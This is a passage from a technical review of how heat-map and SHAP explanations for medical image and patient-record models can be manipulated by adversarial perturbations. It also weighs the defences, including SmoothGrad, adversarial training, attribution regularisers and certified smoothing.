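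The low PSC in the robustness experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because the attack keeps the predictions almost constant, leaving little variation for the changes in the maps to correlate with. A method whose maps barely changed would also get a PSC near zero, and if the maps never changed, the PSC would be undefined because the formula would divide by zero. A high PSC can also mislead. If four predictions change by 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and their maps by 0.002, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.008, the PSC is 1 even though the maps barely change.

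The SSIM and AUROC figures don't have this problem, and they are poor enough to be a concern by themselves. An attacker who knows the network can put the explanation's highlight in an empty corner of the image without changing the diagnosis.

### Attackers who cannot see inside the model

Attacking a hospital's network is harder because its design and parameters are usually secret. Zhang and colleagues attacked a commercial vendor's prototype without access to either. They altered films to fool three networks of their own, then tested whether those films would also fool the prototype. The prototype's average AUROC on four findings dropped by 8.6%, while its heat maps kept an SSIM above 0.88.

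They conclude that the maps could be irrelevant to the prototype's output. But a drop of 8.6% suggests that many predictions changed only slightly, in which case the maps should be similar. The films whose predictions did flip would be a better test. The experiment also tested only sensitivity, so it is no evidence that an outsider could move the prototype's heat map to a chosen place.

Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, attack the explanation directly, using only a model's predictions and heat maps. For a photograph of a dog, they find the class the model ranks second, say cat, and take the cat photograph that the model classifies most confidently. They then faintly blend the pixels highlighted most in the cat's heat map into the dog photograph. This single-step attack changed the explanations more than random noise of comparable strength did, without large changes in the model's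 confidence.

The faintest blend they tried gives the cat's pixels a weight of 3%, which can shift a pixel by almost 8 grey levels, about four times Repetto and colleagues' limit. The blending experiments used everyday photographs, and the method may not work as well on radiographs, where images of different classes look much more alike.

### Could radiologists see the difference?

Zhang and colleagues showed two radiologists 270 pairs of films, each an original and its altered copy, and asked them to identify the copy. The radiologists had first practised on 150 labelled pairs. One, with 15 years of experience in chest imaging, got 121 pairs right (44.8%). The other, with two years of postdoctoral experience, got 63 (23.3%).

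Guessing would give about 135 correct answers. The score of 121 is compatible with guessing, but 63 is almost nine standard deviations below it. If the reader who scored 63 had to choose one film from every pair, he must have seen a real difference and picked the wrong film 207 times, so the alterations would have been visible. More likely, readers could leave a pair unanswered, and unanswered pairs counted as wrong. Zhang and colleagues don't mention such an option, so the percentages are hard to interpret.

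They also suggest that experience helps readers spot altered films. Two readers are too few to show that, and the better one did no better than chance. Even so, the alterations are probably hard to see, and in practice a radiologist has no original to compare with.

### Ordinary damage to an image

An image's pixels can change without an attack. Repetto and colleagues compared their attack with ordinary corruptions: lower contrast, JPEG compression and speckle (a grainy noise). They used three MedMNIST collections at 224 by 224 pixels: photographs of skin lesions, cross-sections of the retina and chest X-rays of children. They tested eight explanation methods on four convolutional networks and two on four transformers. Because the attack is slow, they ran it on 100 images per method, but they applied the ordinary corruptions to every test image.

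On convolutional networks, the SSIM between the maps before and after the attack was 0.27 to 0.45 for plain gradients and 0.62 to 0.93 for SmoothGrad. The table shows the SSIM for one of these networks, ResNet-50, on chest X-rays. Grad-CAM++ refines Grad-CAM by also using second derivatives.

| | Attack (2/255) | Lower contrast | JPEG | Speckle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
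| Integrated Gradients | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.41 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| *Accuracy of the network* | *class held* | *0.94* | *0.87* | *0.64* |

For plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, saving the image as a JPEG damaged the explanations about as much as the attack did. A hospital that uses these methods should therefore be at least as concerned about compression in its image archive as about attackers. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ were far more stable under ordinary corruption than under attack, so a developer who tested them only with ordinary corruption would overestimate how well they withstand attacks.

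The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the ordinary corruptions aren't held to the limit of 2/255 and often changed the diagnosis. Speckle, for example, lowered the network's accuracy from 0.94 on unaltered films to 0.64. When a prediction changes, the map should usually change too, and averaging over all the films mixes these cases with real instability. The contrast column is the least affected by this problem, since accuracy stayed at 0.94. Even there, the two maps from Integrated Gradients had an SSIM of only 0.49.

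### Does SmoothGrad set its own ceiling?

SmoothGrad's SSIM in the table is strangely constant. It stays between 0.61 and 0.64 under four very different disturbances, while Grad-CAM's ranges from 0.41 to 0.87. SmoothGrad's SSIM is also nearly constant on the skin photographs with the same network (0.61 to 0.62) and on the retinal images, where it is higher (0.72 to 0.77).

Because SmoothGrad adds random noise, two runs on the same image will differ. If that difference alone gives an SSIM of 0.62, a disturbance with no effect would also score 0.62. Repetto and colleagues don't report a repeat run on unchanged images, or how many copies they averaged, so their results can't rule this out.

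*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) studied how LIME's ranking of features changes when a numerical feature such as age is divided into a few bands. With the same random seed, the rankings before and after had a correlation of at least 0.986. Two runs on unchanged data with different seeds had a correlation of only 0.944. Without this repeat run, an experimenter who changed the seed along with the data could have mistaken LIME's own randomness for an effect of the bands.

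If sampling noise explains the 0.62, SmoothGrad may withstand attacks better than the figure suggests. But a clinician who ran the software twice on the same film would then see two maps that differ as much as those of an original and an attacked film. Using more copies would reduce this difference. In a simple model where each map is a fixed pattern plus sampling noise, using four times as many copies would raise the correlation between runs from 0.62 to about 0.87.

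Noise probably explains only part of the change. With DenseNet-121 on chest X-rays, SmoothGrad's SSIM ranged from 0.61 under lower contrast to 0.74 under attack. Repetto and colleagues found that SmoothGrad's maps drifted further from the originals as they raised the attack limit from 1/255 to 16/255.

### Transformers and the choice of measure

Repetto and colleagues tested two explanation methods on the transformers: AttnLRP, which adapts layer-wise relevance propagation to them, and LibraGrad, which corrects the gradients during backpropagation. Under attack, AttnLRP's explanations kept an SSIM of 0.53 to 1.00, and LibraGrad's only 0.27 to 0.59.

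The values near 1.00 all come from retinal images. They might mean that AttnLRP is very stable there, or that the search failed to find a damaging perturbation. An attack gives only a lower bound on the worst possible change, because a better search might find a more damaging one. Comparing the attack with random noise of the same size would be a useful check, since an attack that did no more harm than noise would not be working.

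The ranking under ordinary corruption depends on the measure. On skin photographs compressed as JPEGs, AttnLRP had the higher SSIM (0.59 to 0.76, compared with 0.33 to 0.64), but LibraGrad scored higher on convolution density agreement, a measure that Repetto and colleagues introduced (0.70 to 0.79, compared with 0.53 to 0.65). This measure averages each map over 3-by-3-pixel squares, rescales it to sum to 1, and subtracts the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two maps from 1. It is meant to treat two maps as similar if they highlight neighbouring pixels.

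That is a sensible aim, since a clinician won't care if a highlight moves by one pixel. But agreement scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. By a rough calculation, two unrelated maps of random speckle, with negative values removed, would score about 0.9. On chest X-rays with ResNet-50, plain gradients scored 0.76, slightly above SmoothGrad's 0.75, and Repetto and colleagues took such scores as a sign that the overall structure of gradient maps survives the attack. Comparing maps from different patients would show how much of that 0.76 to expect from any two maps.

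### Patient records and SHAP

Explanations of risk scores from patient records can be manipulated too. Baniecki and Biecek (2022), in *Manipulating SHAP via Adversarial Data Perturbations (Student Abstract)*, developed an algorithm that manipulates SHAP by perturbing tabular data. The algorithm works with any type of model, and they tested it on healthcare and finance prediction tasks. They stress how much SHAP depends on the distribution of the data.

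A linear risk score makes this dependence easy to see. Suppose that

$$\text{risk} = 0.01 \times \text{age} + 0.2 \times \text{creatinine} - 0.5$$

and that a patient is 70 years old with a creatinine of 2.0, which gives a risk of 0.6. In a linear model with independent features, each SHAP value is the weight times the difference between the patient's value and the average in a comparison group. If the group has an average age of 50 and an average creatinine of 1.2, age gets 0.20 and creatinine gets 0.16. If someone swaps in a group with an average age of 60, age gets 0.10 and creatinine still gets 0.16. The top reason for the patient's risk has changed, although the model, the patient's record and the risk are all exactly the same.

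Both explanations are correct, but they compare the patient with different people. A hospital should therefore keep the comparison group fixed and protect it as carefully as it protects the model.

Changes to the record itself matter most for models with thresholds, such as random forests. Suppose a model adds 0.3 to the risk if glucose is at least 126 and another 0.3 if body mass index (BMI) is at least 30, and that a fifth of the comparison group meets each threshold. A patient with a glucose of 127 and a BMI of 29.8 gets SHAP values of $+0.24$ for glucose and $-0.06$ for BMI. With a glucose of 125 and a BMI of 30.1, the risk is the same but the two SHAP values are swapped. Such small differences could easily arise between two visits. In a linear model, by contrast, small changes to a record can cause only small changes in its SHAP values.

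*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that SHAP explanations can be unstable for patients near a decision boundary. Clinicians are most likely to want explanations for these same patients. Käsbohrer, Mair and Jiang (2026), in *Assessing Explanation Fragility of SHAP using Counterfactuals*, report that small, realistic changes to a patient's record can greatly shift the importance SHAP assigns to each feature. They compare each record with its nearest counterfactuals, which are plausible variants for which the model predicts a different outcome. Some of the shift is legitimate, because a different prediction calls for a different explanation.

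The same caveat applies to Karikari, who attacked a random forest for diabetes and logistic regression models for heart disease and stroke, keeping the input changes within clinically plausible limits. The attacks targeted the predictions, and they worked by altering the inputs that were easiest to change rather than those that mattered most overall. In the diabetes example, SHAP's top-ranked feature changed along with the prediction. Deliberately steering the explanations proved very difficult once the models had defences.

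SHAP has a problem similar to SmoothGrad's. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) found that explanations can differ substantially between repeated runs on the same person and model. For cancer records, *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology* recommends resampling the data and reporting a confidence interval for each SHAP value. If the interval includes zero, a clinician would at least know not to give that feature much weight.

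Patient records have no obvious equivalent of 2/255. A 10% change in body weight can be harmless, but a 10% rise in body temperature, from 37 °C to 40.7 °C, means a high fever. *Explainability in action* proposes that future tests use ranges suited to each biomarker instead of generic random noise. The variation between repeated measurements of the same patient would be a natural choice for each range.

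### Is a changed map wrong?

In the sine example, both gradients are correct, so an unstable gradient map can accurately describe an unstable network. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, argue that the usual tests therefore penalize the explanation method for the network's weaknesses. The network may process two films differently even when they look the same to a person. In one of their examples, slight random noise led the network to misclassify about half the copies of an image, and slightly stronger noise raised that to 85%.

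They propose comparing explanations only between inputs that the network also treats as similar. If $F_y$ is the score for the predicted class before the network converts it to a probability, an image $\tilde{x}$ counts as similar to $x$ when

$$|F_y(x) - F_y(\tilde{x})| \le \delta \quad \text{and} \quad \|\tilde{x} - x\|_2 \le \rho$$

Here $\delta$ is a limit on the difference in scores, not a perturbation. A separate neural network, trained for about three minutes per chest X-ray, generates such images. The robustness score is the average distance between their maps and the original map.

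To test the new score, Kiourti and colleagues trained a good and a bad model on the same data, with accuracies of 94.5% and 76.5% for chest X-rays. Mean sensitivity, an older score that averages how much the map changes between an image and nearby training images, ranked guided backpropagation third for the good chest X-ray model and last for the bad one. The new score ranked the methods in the same order for both models, which they take as evidence that it measures the methods and not the networks. This evidence is weak, because an alphabetical list of the methods would also be the same for both models.

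The condition on the output is also loose. They deliberately choose a large $\delta$, and their example images use 5.0. In a model with two classes, a drop of 5 in the model's score can take the probability from 99.3% to 50%, which few clinicians would call the same prediction. Even with $\delta = 0$, the sine example would meet the condition, since its two inputs are similar and have the same output but very different gradients. Matching the outputs removes one source of disagreement between explanations, but the curvature of the network can still cause them to differ. And because the robustness score is an average, a single perturbation that moves the map to an empty corner of the image would hardly change it.

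A clinician wants to know which parts of the film account for the diagnosis, but a gradient describes the effect of changes much smaller than the noise in the scan. In the sine example, resetting $x_2$ from 0.0314 to 0 leaves the output unchanged, so $x_2$ did not account for any of it. In this example, the map was as misleading for the clinician's purpose before the attack as after it, and the attack revealed this.

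A developer can check on real films whether a map shows what the diagnosis depends on by covering the highlighted region before and after an attack. If covering the top right corner of Zhang and colleagues' altered films left the predictions unchanged, the new maps would be wrong about what the diagnosis depends on, even if every gradient was correct. If the predictions collapsed, the network would have started to depend on the corner, and the developer would need to fix the network. This check is essential for Grad-CAM because its map is not the derivative of the score with respect to the pixels, so nobody can defend it as a correct gradient.

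Favoring stable explanations can also mean favoring less accurate ones. Kiourti and colleagues ranked SmoothGrad second for robustness but last for fidelity, which measures how well the scores predict the effect of removing features. This trade-off is not universal, since SmoothGrad was both smooth and accurate on Siegel and colleagues' brain scans. But it can arise in cases like the patient close to both the glucose and the body mass thresholds, where an explanation that stayed the same across that tiny change would hide the switch in the model's reason.

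A changed explanation can also help reveal an attack. *Attack-agnostic Adversarial Detection on Medical Data Using Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) used explanations to detect inputs altered to cause a wrong prediction, and reports 77% success on patient records and 88% on chest X-rays. This works as long as the attacker ignores the explanation. In Zhang and colleagues' sensitivity experiment, the attack changed the diagnosis but kept the heat map nearly the same, as an attacker who knew about this detection method would try to do.

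## Can averaging or training keep explanations stable?

A developer can make heat maps steadier by averaging the maps of many noisy copies of an image, which leaves the network unchanged, or by retraining the network so that its gradients vary less between similar images. Both approaches work to some degree. But averaging can hide how the network behaves, and some training methods designed to protect explanations did worse than ordinary adversarial training once a researcher attacked them properly.

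### Averaging the gradients

SmoothGrad is the standard averaging method. If $M(x)$ is the gradient map of image $x$, Smilkov and colleagues compute

$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} M(x + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

They recommend a noise level $\sigma$ of 10% to 20% of the image's intensity range, and saw little change in the maps beyond 50 copies. They judged the maps by eye, on photographs and handwritten digits, and did not test the maps against adversarial attacks.

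The function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 0.01\sin(100\,x_2)$ from the earlier example shows what averaging does. The second entry of its gradient, $\cos(100\,x_2)$, swings from 1 to −1 when $x_2$ moves from 0 to 0.0314. With Gaussian noise, the average of that entry is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos(100(x_2 + \varepsilon))\big] = e^{-(100\sigma)^2/2}\cos(100\,x_2)$$

For $\sigma = 0.05$, the factor in front of the cosine is $e^{-12.5}$, or about 0.000004. The explanation is therefore almost exactly $(1, 0)$ at every point, and moving $x_2$ now barely changes it.

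That result assumes infinitely many copies. With 50 copies, the second entry is the average of 50 almost random values between −1 and 1, so it typically differs from zero by about 0.1. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take about 5,000 copies.

The noise also creates impossible images, because about half of the noisy copies give a black pixel a value below black. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes up to 12.62% of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps to such out-of-range values. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) advises keeping the copies within the valid range. But resetting negative values to black makes black areas brighter on average, by about 15 grey levels out of 255 when $\sigma$ is 15% of the range. On a chest film, this would make a pneumothorax harder to see.

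### Does a steadier map describe the network less well?

At $x_2 = 0$, the true gradient of the example function is $(1, 1)$, but SmoothGrad gives $(1, 0)$. The table shows how SmoothGrad's second entry depends on the noise level, assuming it averages enough noisy copies of the input.

| Noise level $\sigma$ | Change in the entry when $x_2$ moves from 0 to 0.0314 | Error relative to the true gradient at $x_2 = 0$ |
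|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 1.21 | 0.39 |
| 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| 0.05 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Making an explanation map more stable makes it less accurate about the local gradient. If a network's gradient differs between two similar images, a map that is the same for both must be wrong about at least one of them.

One reply is that explanations should not be judged against the local gradient. If $x_2$ falls from 0 to −0.001, the output drops by 0.001, as the plain gradient implies, while SmoothGrad implies no change. If $x_2$ instead falls to −0.2, the output drops by only 0.009. The plain gradient implies a drop of 0.2, an error of 0.19, while SmoothGrad's error is 0.009. So which explanation is more faithful depends on the size of the changes it is meant to describe, and two scans of the same patient differ by much more than 0.001.

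Averaging also helps in the earlier example of a patient with lung opacities of density 0.50 on the left and 0.49 on the right, where the model's score equals the higher density. With $\sigma = 0.05$, SmoothGrad gives the left lung an attribution of 0.56 and the right lung 0.44. When the right-hand density rises by 0.02, the two attributions swap, but both lungs stay highlighted.

This reply holds only if whatever the noise hides is unimportant, which isn't always true. Suppose a network correctly detects a hairline fracture that is only 5 grey levels darker than the surrounding bone. Noise at 15% of the range has a standard deviation of 38 grey levels, so the fracture would be hard to see in any of the copies. The averaged map would then describe how the network responds to films on which the fracture has almost disappeared. A developer can check for this by running the network on the noisy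 copies. If it misses the fracture in most of them, the averaged map does not explain the original diagnosis.

### Smoothing the network instead

A better way to avoid the trade-off is to change the network. If training removed the ripple from the example function and left $f = x_1$, the output would change by at most 0.01 and the plain gradient would be $(1, 0)$ everywhere, so the map would be both stable and exactly right. *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (2020) points out that training does not change the attribution method, so the axioms behind Integrated Gradients still hold.

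The simplest approach is to add a penalty on the gradient's size to the training loss, as Smilkov and colleagues suggested for future work. A curvature penalty is more direct because it targets the matrix of second derivatives, $H$. In the example function, the gradient in $x_2$ never exceeds 1 but the second derivative reaches 100, so the ripple adds far more to a curvature penalty than to a gradient penalty.

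For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, $H$ has about 2.5 billion entries. A program can avoid computing them all by comparing the gradients at two nearby images, which gives the curvature in one direction. Dombrowski and colleagues also proposed replacing ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, with softplus, the smooth function $\log(1 + e^{\beta z})/\beta$. A smaller $\beta$ makes the corner rounder.

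Another kind of penalty rewards a gradient that points in the same direction as the image, when both are treated as long lists of numbers. The reason is easiest to see in a linear classifier with weights $w$, whose decision changes where $w^\top x = 0$. The distance from an image $x$ to that boundary is

$$\frac{|w^\top x|}{\|w\|} = \|x\|\,|\cos\theta|$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the gradient $w$ and the image. For a given image, better alignment means that an attacker has to change more to flip the decision. The drawback for chest films is again that air is black. If black has the value zero, a perfectly aligned gradient is also zero there, and the map can't highlight a pneumothorax.

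### Robust attribution regularisation

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, built a penalty from Integrated Gradients. For an image $x$ with label $y$ and a network with parameters $\theta$, they minimise

$$\ell(x, y; \theta) + \lambda \max_{x' \in N(x, \epsilon)} s\big(\mathrm{IG}(x, x')\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the ordinary loss and $N(x, \epsilon)$ contains all images within $\epsilon$ of $x$. $\mathrm{IG}(x, x')$ gives each pixel, or each neuron of a chosen layer, a score for its share of the change in the loss between $x$ and $x'$, and $s$ measures the overall size of these scores. During training, a program searches for the $x'$ that makes the penalty largest.

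The formula helps explain why ordinary adversarial training also protects explanations. By completeness, the scores add up to $\ell(x') - \ell(x)$. If $s$ sums the scores and $\lambda = 1$, the two copies of $\ell(x)$ cancel and the objective becomes the loss on the worst nearby image, which is what ordinary adversarial training minimises.

But this control is weak because positive and negative attributions can cancel. In the two-lung example, with the model's score in place of the loss, suppose the left density falls from 0.50 to 0.49 and the right rises from 0.49 to 0.50. The model's score does not change, but Integrated Gradients gives the left lung −0.005 and the right lung +0.005. These sum to zero, while their absolute values sum to 0.01. Chen, Wu and colleagues therefore sum absolute values.

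Even this version can miss an unstable map. Compare the two-lung model with one whose score is the average of the two densities. If each density can change by up to 0.01, the largest possible penalty is 0.01 for both models. Yet a clinician who ran Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero would see the whole highlight jump from one lung to the other in the first model and almost no change in the second. The penalty is computed along the short path from $x$ to $x'$, whereas the clinician's map is computed along the long path from the baseline. In effect, the penalty limits how strongly the loss responds to small changes, which is not quite the same as limiting how much the map moves. Chen, Wu and colleagues prove a related result, that their penalty becomes a penalty on the size of the gradient when the integral is approximated in the crudest way.

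It can still help in practice. For one photograph of a flower, an attack that did not change the prediction left only 0.1% of the 1,000 most important pixels the same. With two versions of the new training, 58.8% and 60.1% stayed the same. On four collections (digits, clothing, traffic signs and flowers), the method consistently gave more stable attributions than ordinary adversarial training and protected the predictions about as well. However, the penalty was still much larger than the ordinary loss when training ended, which suggests that the optimisation had not fully worked. Chen, Wu and colleagues motivate their method with a model that detects tumours, but none of these collections is medical.

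### Testing a defence with the right attack

A defence can look strong because the attack was weak. To attack SmoothGrad, for example, an attacker must optimise the averaged map that the clinician will see. With 50 copies and 100 steps, this requires computing 5,000 gradient maps per image. Attacking the plain gradient map takes much less computation, but if that attack fails to change the averaged map, it is only weak evidence that SmoothGrad is safe.

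Noppel (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, shows that a weak attack can make an undefended network seem safer than it is. He tried to make undefended networks misclassify an image while the explanation map highlighted a square of his choosing. The map showed the square in only 22.6% of cases when the attack pushed the prediction away from the correct class, but in 99.3% when it aimed for the most probable wrong class. The first version of the attack had put too much weight on the prediction.

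Noppel then retested several defences on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, using Grad-CAM maps and a limit of 8/255 per pixel. He tuned the attack separately for each defended network and ran it for 500 steps. Attacks on the explanation needed at least 200 steps to reach full strength, while attacks on the prediction levelled off much sooner.

Three versions of ordinary adversarial training did best. An attack that tried to draw the square without changing the prediction never succeeded against any of them. Noppel also adapted robust attribution regularisation to Grad-CAM. This attack succeeded against it at least 98% of the time when training had used only attacks that preserve the prediction, but at most 1% of the time when training had used attacks that change the prediction. This suggests that most of the protection came from defending the prediction, although Noppel does not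 know why. His search for training settings also went badly in the cases that failed, so a better search might improve those results.

Two other defences, ATEX and CRC, also failed to stop this attack. Both train on altered images, but not the worst possible ones. CRC, for instance, compares the gradients of an image and a randomly perturbed copy, which teaches the network to handle random noise but not a deliberate attack.

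Ordinary adversarial training was also much faster, taking 91 to 96 seconds per pass through the training data, compared with 612 for robust attribution regularisation and 757 for ATEX. But it made the networks less accurate. The original networks classified at least 91.57% of unaltered images correctly, and the methods that trained on attacks against explanations lost roughly 5 to 21 percentage points. Ordinary adversarial training generally lost more, and few hospitals would accept such a loss in exchange for more stable heat maps.

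Noppel also points out that a network could perfectly satisfy the stability penalty in his adaptation of robust attribution regularisation by giving every image the same map. He therefore measured how much each defended network's maps differed from the original network's on unaltered images. This would expose a constant map, but it can also count against a good defence, because if training stops a network from relying on the metal token in a chest film, its map should change.

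### Robust networks on fracture X-rays

Najafi and colleagues took five adversarially trained networks and a standard one, all trained on everyday photographs, and retrained only the last layer of each to detect fractures in medical images. Under an attack of 4/255, the standard network's accuracy fell from 93.48% to 0%, while the adversarially trained networks kept between 69% and 87%.

The robust networks were also more accurate on unaltered X-rays, at 97.6% to 99.2%. This is encouraging after the losses on CIFAR-10, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because the standard network was a ResNet and some of the robust ones were newer transformers, which might have been more accurate anyway.

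The robust networks' maps also matched the surgeons' judgement better. The top 5% of pixels in the standard network's gradient map covered 10% of the points that surgeons had marked as important for the diagnosis, compared with 17% to 33% for the robust networks. A random map would cover about 5%, and Integrated Gradients on the standard network covered 3.6%.

These results are about plausibility, since Najafi and colleagues did not attack the maps. Adversarial training might also encourage some shortcuts. A change of 4 grey levels can hide a faint opacity but not a bright metal token, so a network trained to withstand such changes could rely more on the token. Its maps would then be stable and faithful, but the network would still be unsafe at another hospital.

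### Larger learning rates

Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, aim for stable gradients with almost no extra computation. They train with a large learning rate, close to the point where training becomes unstable, instead of adding a penalty.

A one-parameter example shows why this could work. If the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}a\theta^2$, each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $\theta$ by $1 - \eta a$. Training settles only if the curvature $a$ is below $2/\eta$. With a learning rate of 0.01, it can settle in minima with curvature below 200, but with a rate of 0.1, the curvature must be below 20. Large learning rates favour networks whose loss is flat with respect to their parameters.

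A loss that is flat in the parameters also tends to have limited curvature in the pixels. The first layer multiplies pixels by weights, so a small change to an image's pixels affects the network's output for that image in the same way as some change to the weights. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove a version of this under several assumptions, including that the loss has continuous second derivatives. ReLU networks don't meet this condition, so the proof suggests the result for the ones they tested but doesn't guarantee it.

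The main experiments used Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes. Sensitivity here means the largest change in the direction of the gradient map that an attack can produce, minus a penalty if the output changes too. It is 0 if the direction stays the same and close to 2 if the direction reverses.

| Training | ResNet-50: accuracy | ResNet-50: sensitivity | ViT-B/16: accuracy | ViT-B/16: sensitivity |
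|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |
| Gradient penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Softplus from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Softplus after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |

For ResNet-50, a sensitivity of 0.61 corresponds to rotating the map by at least about 35 degrees, and 0.10 to about 6 degrees. The gradient penalty worked about as well as the large learning rate but took roughly four times as long to train. Switching to softplus after training made ResNet-50's maps perfectly stable, but only because it broke the network, whose accuracy fell to chance.

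The large learning rate raised accuracy by six points, which makes the ordinary network a weak baseline. A developer who had already tuned the learning rate for accuracy might have most of this benefit without knowing it. Mehrpanah and colleagues used no medical data and trained every network from scratch. Developers of medical models often start from a pretrained network, a case the researchers leave to future work.

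The benefit often does not carry over to attention maps, which show how strongly a transformer weights each patch of an image. A function called softmax turns the patches' scores into weights that add up to 1. If two patches score 0.50 and 0.49, their weights are 0.502 and 0.498, and swapping the scores hardly changes the weights. If the network first multiplies the scores by 500, the weights are 0.993 and 0.007, and the same swap moves nearly all the attention to the other patch. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that large learning rates lead to more concentrated attention, so attention maps can become easier to manipulate even as gradient maps become more stable.

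Replacing softmax attention with a form whose weights need not add up to 1 restored the benefit. But developers then can't reuse pretrained weights, and the result depended heavily on which function replaced softmax.

### Guiding the network to the right region

A stable map can still point to the wrong evidence. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, try to prevent this by also training the network's map to match a guide map $M(x)$, which marks where the evidence should be. If $\Phi(x)$ is the Grad-CAM map and $x^{\mathrm{adv}}$ an attacked copy of the image, the main terms of their loss are

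$$\ell_{\mathrm{cls}} + \lambda_1\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x^{\mathrm{adv}})\big) + \lambda_4\|\Phi(x) - \Phi(x^{\mathrm{adv}})\|_2\Big] + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{BCE}\big(\Phi(x), M(x)\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The bracketed part keeps the prediction and the map similar on the two copies, and the last term measures the mismatch between the map and the guide. A further term, called a regulariser, trains the network on blends of two images from the same class.

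Chen, Chen and colleagues use a greyscale copy of the image as the default guide to avoid annotation, though a radiologist's outlines could also serve. In colour photographs, the greyscale copy roughly picks out objects and their edges. A chest film is already greyscale, so the network would learn to produce a map that resembles the film itself, bright over the bones, the heart and the metal token, and dark over a pneumothorax. The method would need real annotations to be useful on chest films. In a side test with human-made guides, networks' accuracy on one unfamiliar collection of photographs rose from 39.0% to 45.4%.

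On eight sets of photographs, including camera-trap images of animals, the method kept 42% to 98% accuracy under attack, compared with 4% to 39% for ordinary training. Accuracy on unaltered images rose or fell by less than three percentage points. The reported increase in training time is only 16%, which is hard to believe as a comparison with ordinary training if the method trains with the same ten-step attack used in the tests, because each step requires another forward and backward pass through the network.

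Evidence that the guide map itself helps is mixed. Chen, Chen and colleagues measured how far the predicted probability fell when they removed the highlighted region, and how much of that probability remained when they kept only that region. Adding the guide improved the first score on four of the eight sets and worsened it on the other four. It worsened the second score on six. They emphasise the sets on which the guide helped in their discussion.

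Their attacks also targeted only the predictions. The evidence that the maps are stable consists of before-and-after pictures for three photographs, which don't show whether the maps would withstand an attack designed to change them.

### Safer sampling for SHAP and LIME

SHAP and LIME have a different weakness because they run the model on artificial patients. Chen, Chen and colleagues cite work by Slack and colleagues showing that an adversary can make such methods highlight arbitrary features without affecting the model's real output. A dishonest developer could build a model that recognises artificial patients, for instance by very high creatinine with normal urea, and applies a harmless rule to them. The explanation would then describe the harmless rule, even though the model used a different rule to score real patients' risk.

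One defence is to draw only combinations of values that occur in real patients, which makes the artificial inputs harder to recognise. Repeated runs will still differ at random, but a developer can reduce these differences by drawing more samples.

Realistic sampling can also make an explanation less faithful. Suppose that a risk score equals a patient's creatinine, measured in standard deviations from the average, and ignores urea. The two have a correlation of 0.8, and both are 2 standard deviations above average in this patient. If SHAP draws creatinine values that fit the patient's urea, then knowing the urea alone raises the expected score from 0 to 1.6. Creatinine gets a SHAP value of 1.2 and urea gets 0.8, so urea appears to account for 40% of a score that doesn't use it. Sampling the two independently would correctly give urea zero, but it would also produce the unrealistic patients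 that a model built to deceive can detect.

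## Can the stability of an explanation be guaranteed?

An attack's failure to change a heat map doesn't prove that the map is stable, because another attack might succeed. Tests of defences can also conflict. Noppel found that ordinary adversarial training protected Grad-CAM maps best, but Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, found that it barely helped gradient maps of handwritten digits. Under their attack, 58.5% of the most important pixels stayed the same with adversarial training and 57.3% without it.

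Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, recount that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed to work. The alternative is a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation up to a stated size can cause the failure, including perturbations nobody has tried. Most practical certification methods are conservative, so they may fail to certify a stable explanation map because they can't prove that it is stable.

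### From noise to a safe radius

Cohen and colleagues certify predictions with randomised smoothing, and the same idea works for heat maps. A program adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of an image, computes a heat map for each copy and counts how often a given pixel is rated important. The smoothed map marks the pixel as important if the probability $p$ of that rating is above one half.

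The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and a perturbation $\delta$ shifts the whole cloud. In the worst case, all the copies in which the pixel is unimportant lie behind a flat boundary in the direction of the shift. Only distance along that direction then matters, and the boundary is $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ standard deviations from the centre of the cloud, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function and $\Phi^{-1}$ its inverse. The shift brings the boundary closer by $\|\delta\|_2/\sigma$ standard deviations, so the new probability is at least

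$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

This stays above one half as long as the perturbation is shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

For $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.9$, the radius is $0.25 \times 1.28 \approx 0.32$. Raising $p$ to 0.99 increases the radius to only 0.58.

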